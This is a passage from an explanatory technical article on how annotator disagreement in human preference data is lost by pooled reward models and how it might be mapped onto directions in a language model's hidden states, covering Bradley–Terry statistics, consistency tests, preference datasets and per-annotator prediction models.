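# Mapping annotator disagreement onto directions in a model's representation space

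## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. People called annotators read two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer, and training then pushes the assistant towards answers of the preferred kind. Annotators often disagree, but the standard method combines their choices into a single score, which hides the disagreement. Researchers are trying to preserve it in several ways. A language model converts every text into a long list of numbers, i.e. a point in a space of many dimensions, and some researchers study whether the matters on which people disagree correspond to particular directions in that space.

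Suppose a user has six months of savings, wants to leave a salaried job to open a bakery, and asks whether this is a good idea. Response A bluntly says no, because six months is too short, and recommends keeping the job and trying a weekend market stall first. Response B hedges, saying that the answer depends on rent, local demand and the user's appetite for risk, and explains what to find out. Of every 100 annotators, 60 lean towards A and 40 towards B. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a similar pair, a brusque and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, to show that training on human feedback mostly changes style. Mathematics and code have a separate stage of training in which a program can check the answer, but there is no comparable check for whether A is better than B.

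### From choices to rewards

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, together with a record of which one an annotator preferred. A reward model gives each response a number, its reward. Developers fit the reward model to a large collection of preference pairs and then use its scores as the training signal for the assistant. The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

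The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, +2 gives 88.1%, and −2 gives 11.9%. Fitting the model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data. The predictions depend only on differences in reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

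Louis Thurstone modelled paired comparisons in psychology in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. Researchers began using it to train language models only around 2020. Research on labelling text developed separately, and Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey it in *Beyond Consensus*. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method assumed that each item had one true label and treated departures from it as annotators' errors. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned whether a single truth exists for such labels. In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues set out perspectivism, which treats differing labels as information about the annotators.

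### What pooling does to a split

Give the bakery example numbers. For 60% of people the reward of A exceeds that of B by 2, and for the other 40% it falls short by 2. Everyone has a firm leaning, though nobody is perfectly consistent: a person who leans towards A still picks B about 12% of the time, through haste or a change of mood. Now collect one choice from each of many people and discard the names. Response A wins

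0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 57.6%

of the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training fits exactly this pooled probability, whenever some set of rewards can represent it. The reward difference that yields 57.6% is ln(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31. An assistant that learns from this reward model gets a mild push towards blunt answers for every user, including the 40% who would much rather not have them.

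A population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, with a reward difference of 0.31, produces the same data. So does one in which 15.2% of people always choose A and the rest have no preference and guess. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out the whole range of populations that share one pooled percentage, and prove that no statistical test on anonymous choices can tell two of them apart with a worst-case error below one half, the error rate of random guessing.

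Nor is 0.31 the average of what people want. The average reward difference in the split population is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The gap looks harmless here, but it can change the sign. If the 40% felt twice as strongly, at −4, response A would still win 53.6% of comparisons and the pooled model would still favour it, with a difference of +0.14, although the average would now be −0.4. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that this is a general limit: nobody can learn the average reward of a mixed population from anonymous preferences. (Whether the average is the right target is another matter, since it assumes that one person's reward units are comparable with another's.)

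Adding more responses helps a little. If a response C is more hedged than B by the same margin again, each person's reward difference between A and C is +4 or −4. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 57.6% of the time each, but A beats C only 59.6% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry score fitted to the first two comparisons would predict about 65%. This misfit indicates that one score does not describe these people, but it does not show what would, because the choices may depart from the Bradley–Terry formula for reasons other than a split.

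Asking the same person twice is far more informative. The table gives the chance that two answers about A and B conflict, first for two different people and then for one person asked on two occasions.

| Population | A wins | Two people conflict | One person conflicts with their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 57.6% | 48.8% | 21.0% |
| Everyone at +0.31 | 57.6% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
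| 15.2% always choose A, the rest guess | 57.6% | 48.8% | 42.4% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of conflict exactly measures the stable part of the disagreement. The gap equals half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer on a scale from −1 to +1. They assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first once that person's leanings are fixed. People who remember their first answer would violate this assumption and would look more settled than they are. The 21% in the first row is plausible, since Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment on four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent around 25% of the time.

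### Hidden states, directions and the tools for finding them

A language model reads text in small pieces, or tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, its hidden state. In the usual design of a reward model, which Lambert describes, a final linear step turns the hidden state h at the last token of the response into a reward:

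r = w·h + b

The product w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. For a pair of responses, the constant b cancels, so the reward difference is w·(h_A − h_B).

A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states, and a text's projection on it measures how much of some property the text has. The weight vector w is the direction along which reward rises fastest. Suppose the space also contains a direction for bluntness, and that A lies one unit further along it than B but the two responses otherwise match. Then the 60% put a weight of +2 on bluntness and the 40% put −2. Bluntness is a contested axis, which means a direction on which annotators' preferences differ stably in strength or sign. The pooled model gives it a weight of only 0.31, so bluntness appears to have little influence even though it determines every annotator's choice. Reward models with a reward basis,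 a small set of directions that all annotators share but each weights differently, are meant to recover the differences that pooling hides.

Whether a given property lies along a direction is an empirical question. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many properties do, owes much to early results on word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence since then, which is mixed. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the property. From a network trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers could identify a stone as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but as the current player's or the opponent's with 99% accuracy.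 Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the property and the texts. The claim that bluntness is a direction is too vague to test until it is narrowed to, say, layer 15 of a particular model and requests for advice.

The standard instrument for such experiments is the linear probe, a simple linear predictor that researchers train on frozen hidden states. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, give the usual recipe. Run labelled texts through the model, record a vector h for each, and find the weights θ that minimise

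Σ (y − θ·h)² + λ‖θ‖²

where y is the label and the second term keeps the weights small, so that the probe does not simply memorise its examples. If θ·h predicts the labels of texts that the probe has not met before, θ is a candidate direction for the property. With place names as texts and latitudes as labels, θ would be a north–south axis.

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the basic form, in which one network encodes a hidden state h as a list of feature strengths f and another rebuilds h from them:

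f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty leaves only a few features active for any one text. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and together the columns form a learned dictionary. The dictionaries that He and colleagues trained on a small Qwen model have about 16,000 or 65,000 entries. Someone still has to work out what each entry stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

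### Two meanings of "a direction for disagreement"

The phrase can refer to an axis on which people take different sides. Two such axes are bluntness, in the bakery example, and the liberal–conservative direction that Kim and colleagues report. Texts fall at different points along such an axis, and readers differ over which end they prefer. The phrase can also refer to an axis that marks items as divisive. A text's projection on that axis measures its contestedness, meaning how divided people are about it. An essay for abortion rights and an essay against them would lie at opposite ends of a political axis but at about the same point on an axis of contestedness.

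Swapping the two responses in a pair distinguishes the two meanings. The difference in bluntness between A and B changes sign, but people remain just as divided about the pair. Any weighted sum of the entries of h_A − h_B also changes sign, so no such sum can measure contestedness. If annotator i has personal weights wᵢ, a natural measure is the variance of wᵢ·(h_A − h_B) across annotators, which is quadratic in the difference. A linear probe for contestedness therefore needs a different input vector, such as the hidden state of the prompt alone.

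The practical uses also differ. Xu and Jurgens distinguish models that predict each annotator's label from models that predict a score or a spread of labels for the item. A model of the item alone can correctly predict a 60/40 split without predicting which annotators are on which side. An assistant could use such a model to flag a question as disputed, but not to identify which users want the blunt answer.

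### Four separate claims

The proposal that training should account for contested directions rests on four claims: people differ in stable ways, these differences can be read from a model's hidden states, the model uses that information, and training should act on it. Each claim can be true even if the next is false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

No study of a language model can establish stable difference, because it is a fact about people. Establishing it requires repeated answers from the same annotators, or at least enough answers from each to show a pattern. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of crowdworkers' and experts' judgments, found few preference datasets that keep each annotator's labels. The widely used HelpSteer2, for example, contains only aggregated scores and no annotator identities.

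A linear probe tests readability. If it succeeds, the information is present in the hidden states in a simple form. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates this with the further claim that the model uses the information to produce its output. Only an intervention can test that claim, by changing the hidden state along the direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

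*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the features a probe detects can differ greatly from those a model uses. The researchers applied a probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the statements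 and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to roughly 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but a feature's prominence in the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour.

Even if an axis passes all of these tests, the developer still has to decide what training should do with it. Saravanan and colleagues state that stable disagreement need not be a difference of values. Perhaps the 60% thought the task was to choose the sounder advice, and the 40% thought it was to choose the reply they would rather receive. Each group would give the same answer if asked again, and the remedy would be clearer instructions to annotators. If both groups understood the task the same way but want different things from an assistant, clearer instructions will not resolve the disagreement. The developer then has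 to decide whether to give each group its own answer, choose one for everybody, or have the assistant ask.

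## Why annotators disagree, and what preference data can record

A 60/40 split over the bakery advice may have at least six causes. Some annotators may have made an error, such as missing a line in response B. Unclear instructions may have led people to judge by different standards. The user's request leaves out many details, so an annotator who pictures a single 25-year-old may favour different advice from one who pictures a parent with a mortgage. Annotators may also differ in taste, such as whether they dislike hedging on any subject, or in values, such as whether they rank security above independence. Others may have had no view and answered because the task required it.

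Only lasting differences between people can produce a contested axis. A slip, or an answer made up on the spot, may well change the following week. An annotator's way of filling in an incomplete request may last, but it predicts little about their choices on other requests. Misreading the instructions can also have lasting effects, which makes it hard to tell apart from taste and values.

### What divides annotators in practice

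In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who chose a response or declared a tie and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point gap between the scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. Both datasets had been public only with combined labels, and the standard release of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. The researchers recovered the separate labels and the missing pairs with help from the datasets' creators.

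A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2 24% do. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Overall agreement was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

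To find the causes, the researchers read 100 randomly drawn diverging pairs from each dataset and arrived at ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
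| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. An underspecified prompt has two reasonable readings. When told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another printed a command prompt and waited. Disputes over refusals are common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to train harmless behaviour. The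 mix of causes therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer collects.

Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for choosing exactly the same set of causes, and somewhat higher when partial matches counted. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than error. They also found that standard reward models favour one response about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

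The taxonomy shows that divided pairs usually contain something on which reasonable people could differ, but it does not show that this is why the annotators split. The coders assigned causes after the fact. If two responses differ greatly in length, a coder will record verbosity even if the annotators were guessing. The study also did not put the same pair to the same person twice, so it cannot show whether the people who chose the short answer about necklaces would choose it again.

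### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should first ask whether a recorded choice expresses a preference at all. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They base this on six decades of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question twice, months apart, many gave answers so weakly related that they seemed to have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on judgment found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although both describe the same odds.

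Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about values, and they would exclude it or give it little weight. A constructed preference carries some, but it may not hold in another context. A measurement artefact reflects a fault in the task or a lapse of attention. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, is fit for methods that represent differences between people. A single answer does not reveal its type, so they propose comparing answers across conditions that ought to make no difference. The simplest comparison repeats a question. For annotator a,

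Temp(a) = (repeated items that a answers the same way) / (all of a's repeated items)

Guessing between two responses would produce a value near 0.5. The other tests reword an item without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the two responses, or check whether a person takes a consistent position across items that concern the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in two existing datasets. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people scored AI responses on a slider from 1 to 100, and some scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because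 it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers judged three pairs of these prompts to be equivalent, but when the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator scored two versions of a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

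These cases prove that the problem exists, but we can't reliably estimate how common it is from them. The researchers coded only inconsistent answers, so we don't know what share of all answers the 25 non-attitudes represent. They also used the content of an exchange to decide whether a preference about it was plausible, which largely guarantees their finding that every inconsistent score on a greeting was a non-attitude. The paper also gives conflicting rates of inconsistency among similar pairs in PRISM. The main text reports 136 of 683 (20%), while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold, and the paper does not reconcile the two. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in roughly half of them the annotator was scoring two different responses, and a gap of 15 points may be an ordinary preference.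 This may affect the larger count more, because PRISM's participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt. A slider score can also depend on the other responses on the screen. The same greeting may get 100 next to three refusals and 50 next to three warmer greetings.

Repeated choices are better evidence, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, people would repeat their choice 68% of the time if everyone chose their favoured response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about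 1.4 in the Bradley–Terry model. That preference is weaker than the firm leanings in the bakery example but much more consistent than guessing, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later relabelled some of the texts. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.442 on average compared with about 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The gap suggests that labels have a stable personal component, but the low values show that much else affects them too. Some of the changes between rounds may reflect learning, since the annotators had gained practice.

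Defenders of current practice have good evidence that individual noise averages out in totals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark built on human preferences about advertisements in AI responses, reports nearly the same overall preferences in random halves of its annotations, with a reliability of about 0.97. But we can't infer individual preferences from a reproducible total, as the three bakery populations with the same 57.6% illustrate.

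Ghafouri and colleagues answer that averaging also fails if the noise is biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average. However, their measure of inconsistency is open to doubt. It divides the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme by the variance across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme will therefore score as inconsistent.

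Another objection is that a more elaborate statistical model could absorb the noise, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability separately. The researchers accept that such models exist and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But they argue that a non-attitude should be treated differently from a preference that shifts with the wording, and that a single noise term would merge the two. They also concede that consistency tests cannot detect stable differences in how annotators read the task, such as whether they take "helpful" to mean informative or supportive. Detecting these differences would take interviews or statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items.

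### Two datasets that keep annotators apart

Work on personal reward models relies heavily on two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 people, born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
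| Language | 1% of comparisons not in English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Link from judgment to person | Pseudonymous ID and survey profile | Separate records for each annotator, with demographic data |
| Median per person | 6 conversations, 19 comparisons | 26 conversations, 67 comparisons |
| People per prompt | One, apart from chance repeats | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| What people record | A score for every response | The favourite of four responses |
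| First set of candidates | Up to four of 21 models, each answering independently | Three responses that one model writes together so as to differ, plus one ordinary response |

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023, with samples from the US and the UK that roughly match the census. Each person completed a survey on their background and values, then wrote their own prompts for about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. The model that scored highest in the opening turn gave two responses in each later turn, and these were more alike and received closer scores than the opening responses. The researchers told every model to stay within 50 words so that length would not affect the scores. This control was sensible for their purposes, but it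 suppresses variation in verbosity, the most frequent source of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

PRISM participants chose their own subjects, so two people's records can differ simply because they asked about different things. Some prompts recurred by chance. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked, in nearly the same words, whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that differences between people persist within these clusters of similar prompts. But at most four of the 21 models answered each person, so these participants would mostly have been scoring different responses.

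Community Alignment was designed so that annotators' judgements overlap. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired the annotators through a data-labelling company and had them judge some prompts from a common list and write others themselves. The annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which gives some evidence of whether a choice depended on content, tone or length. Community Alignment's answer format is less informative than PRISM's. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's scores rank all the responses to a prompt and show how much better one scored than another, whereas Community Alignment asks only for a favourite out of four, which leaves the order of the other three unknown.

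### Candidates that are too alike

Annotators can express preferences only about differences between the responses they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one, but if the model offers four secular replies, their choices will not show this difference.

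The Bradley–Terry model makes the cost explicit. Suppose an annotator puts a weight of 2 on bluntness, and the two responses in every pair differ by d units of bluntness and in nothing else. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated weight is approximately

1 / (d √(n p(1 − p)))

where p is the probability of choosing the blunter response. With d = 1 and 67 choices, the median in Community Alignment, the standard error is about 0.4, so the estimate is usable. With d = 0.1 it is about 2.5, and the data can hardly distinguish this annotator from one whose weight is −2.

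To find out whether real candidates vary enough, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them. Each prompt came with an ordinary response from the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three responses that the researchers had selected, one for each end of a dimension of values and one balanced between them. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers scored each choice of a selected response as 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged the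 scores for each person.

In all five countries, people's averages clustered around the balanced middle but spread into every quadrant. Some of this spread may reflect chance rather than values. Each person made perhaps five to seven relevant choices per dimension. If those choices were random, the averages would also centre on 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

The result for the models holds however much of the human spread is real. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer expressed, which it did with 80–91% accuracy on responses with known labels. In English, all 21 models landed almost exclusively in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, which covered only 41% of the human scores. On average, 15% of sets of four answers from one model contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained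 at least one survival answer. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably make the answers more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) likewise found that when models answered the same open-ended query 50 times, many of the answers were similar or repetitive.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They implement it by asking a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They don't specify any particular value in the request, yet average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional answers and from 30% to 53% for survival answers.

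They then tested whether the change affects what a model can learn. They built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. The candidate responses came from one model answering independently, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from one model writing its responses together. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always prefers the response closer to a given value, and the researchers used its choices to adapt two Llama models by four methods. With independent candidates, even from 21 models, the adapted models beat the originals on the target value only slightly more often than chance. With jointly written candidates, the three methods that retrain the model reached win rates of around 70–90%.

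GPT-4o also judged the final contest. On a hand-labelled sample from PRISM, it was right 85.8% of the time for one dimension and 78.3% for the other, but its errors do not easily explain the gap because it judged all three conditions. The simulated annotator votes for the same value every time, which makes it more single-minded than any person. If a model cannot learn the value from that annotator's votes on independent candidates, it has little chance of learning it from people who change their minds in a third of cases. However, the remedy applies only to what the prompt requests. A model told to vary the values in its answers may not vary their bluntness, and an answer that appeals to faith may also be warmer or longer than a secular one.

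### What a dataset must contain

Mapping disagreement onto directions requires a record of who made each judgment and enough judgments from each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits personal reward directions to two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM. It uses a subset of Community Alignment with a median of 225 preference pairs per person, and has about a tenth as many per person in PRISM. A failure to find personal directions in PRISM could therefore mean only that there were too few judgments from each person. Even the 225 pairs are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because each choice of one favourite out of four yields three pairs.

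Different people must also judge the same items, or differences between people will be mixed up with differences between their prompts. With only ten annotators per prompt, the observed share will typically be off by about 15 percentage points if the true split is 60/40. *Artificial Hivemind* has denser coverage, with 25 ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 prompts.

Preference datasets rarely include repeated judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues selected PRISM and PluriHarms because they contain repeated or near-equivalent items, which more widely used datasets lack. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per person. They estimate that this adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The measurement is still coarse, since an agreement rate of 70% over 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10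 points. A typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons in total, about as many as the recommended repeats alone. Repeating identical questions is also not quite enough, because someone who picks the blunt bakery advice twice has shown only a stable opinion about the bakery. It would take blunt choices on many other requests to indicate a stable weight on bluntness.

Finally, the responses have to differ on the axis in question and, as far as possible, on nothing else. The bakery pair fails this requirement. Response A is blunter than response B, but it also gives different advice, so an annotator could choose A because they like plain speech or because they think six months of savings is too little. In a usable pair, both responses would give the same advice at the same length, one bluntly and the other with hedges.

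## Predicting each annotator's label

When a dataset records who gave each judgment, researchers can train a model to predict each person's judgments separately. The motive came from perspectivism, which holds that differing labels are information about annotators, so a model should try to predict the differences. Most of this work uses labels on single texts, such as whether a post is hateful or a reply is ironic. The methods carry over to preference pairs, because a choice between A and B is also a yes-or-no label, applied to a pair of texts.

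### Soft labels

The smallest change to standard training replaces the majority label with the distribution of labels, known as a soft label. If three of five annotators call a reply ironic, its soft label is 0.6 for "ironic" and 0.4 for "not ironic". The model takes in a text and puts out a probability for each label. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, give the loss that training minimises:

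−Σᵢ Σ_c p_hum(c | xᵢ) log p_θ(c | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, c runs over the possible labels, p_hum is the soft label and p_θ is the model's prediction. For the ironic reply, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model predicts 0.6. A confident prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.85, although its loss would be close to zero if training used the majority label.

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that turn texts into vectors, to detect hate speech, abuse and irony, and to identify the stance of news articles on controversial topics. Training with soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human distributions on all four tasks. On irony, RoBERTa's average distance from the human distribution fell from 0.655 to 0.134, where 0 means identical. Its average confidence also fell, from 98% to 89%, which is appropriate when annotators disagree.

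They also report better classification. On hate speech, RoBERTa's F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 49% to 72%. But a model that labelled every post "not hateful" would score about 48% on this test, so the majority-label model, at 49%, had hardly learned the task.

Soft-label training doesn't use annotators' identities. Apart from how each text is weighted, the loss is the same as if every annotator's label were a separate, anonymous training example. The model can therefore learn how much annotators disagree about a text, but not which annotators gave which labels.

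### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the names. Their model passes a text through BERT to get a vector h of 768 numbers, and then through a small separate layer, or head, for each annotator j:

p(y | x, j) = softmax(W_j h + b_j)

The softmax function turns the scores from each annotator's head into probabilities. Training adjusts the shared encoder and all the heads together. The loss includes only the labels annotators gave, so they don't need to label every text. For any text, the trained model predicts a label for every annotator, including those who never saw it.

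The researchers tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The majority vote of the 18 predicted labels matched the human majority with an F1 of 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models reached only 53.5%, because each learned from one person's labels, and they took seven times as long to train. The shared model scored 63.2% on individual annotators' labels.

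However, each head needs enough labels from its annotator to learn from. On Reddit comments labelled for emotions by 82 people, the same design beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Six annotators had given fewer than 100 training labels, and each emotion was rare, so some heads had no positive examples. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the design beat the majority-label model on four emotions, though the ranges of results still overlapped.

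### A learned vector for each annotator

With thousands of annotators, it is more economical to give each person a vector and let everyone share the rest of the network. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as

p(y | x, j) = softmax(φ(h, e_j))

where h is the text's vector, e_j is the annotator's vector and φ is a learned function that combines them. The text and the annotator's ID go in, and a prediction of that person's label comes out. Training learns φ and a table of annotator vectors.

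Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, built such a model and tested it on TID-8, a collection of eight datasets with recorded disagreement. They multiply e_j by a weight before adding it to the input of the text model:

α = (W_s s) · (W_a e_j)

Here s is the average of the text's word vectors, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. The weight depends on both the text and the annotator, so an annotator's vector can matter a lot for one text and little for another.

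They also tried a second vector, the average of learned vectors for the labels the person gave to other texts. This average can reflect only how often the person uses each label, not which texts received it. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on the five datasets with more than 50 annotators. The last two columns come from a separate test on people absent from the training data.

| Dataset | Annotators | Text only | With label habits | With annotator vector | With both | New people, text only | New people, with annotator vector |
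|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 819 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Emotions | 82 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 1,059 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 496 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

The gain on sentiment is large. In one example, four people rated a sentence about discrimination against older readers −1, 0, −2 and −2. The text-only model predicted −1 for all four, while the model with both vectors predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2. But label habits alone account for most of this gain. Someone who consistently uses the negative end of the scale more often than others may still rank the texts in the same order.

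The humour data are closest to preference pairs, since annotators said which of two texts was funnier or declared a tie. The only possible label habits there are favouring a position and calling many ties, and these add 2.5 points. The annotator vector adds 3.9 points, so differences in taste could explain a little of the gain. The vectors never helped for new people, because training had not adjusted them to any of those people's labels.

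### From a person's vector to a direction among texts

An annotator vector describes a person. Its space is a space of people, in which annotators who label alike tend to lie close together. A hidden state lies in a space of texts. Even when the two kinds of vector have the same number of entries, an entry of e_j does not stand for a property of texts. Getting from one space to the other requires a map, and the simplest is a learned matrix M:

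P(annotator j labels the text "toxic") = σ(h · M e_j)

In this model M e_j is a direction in the space of texts, the one along which annotator j's predicted probability rises fastest.

Suppose somebody posts a photo of a crooked shelf and a friend comments, "Nice work, genius." Let the comment's hidden state be h = (2, 3), with 2 for mockery and 3 for playfulness. Petra's vector is (1, 1), Quentin's is (1, −1), and M has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying gives these directions and predictions:

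| Annotator | e_j | M e_j | Score for the comment | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 88% |
| Quentin | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |

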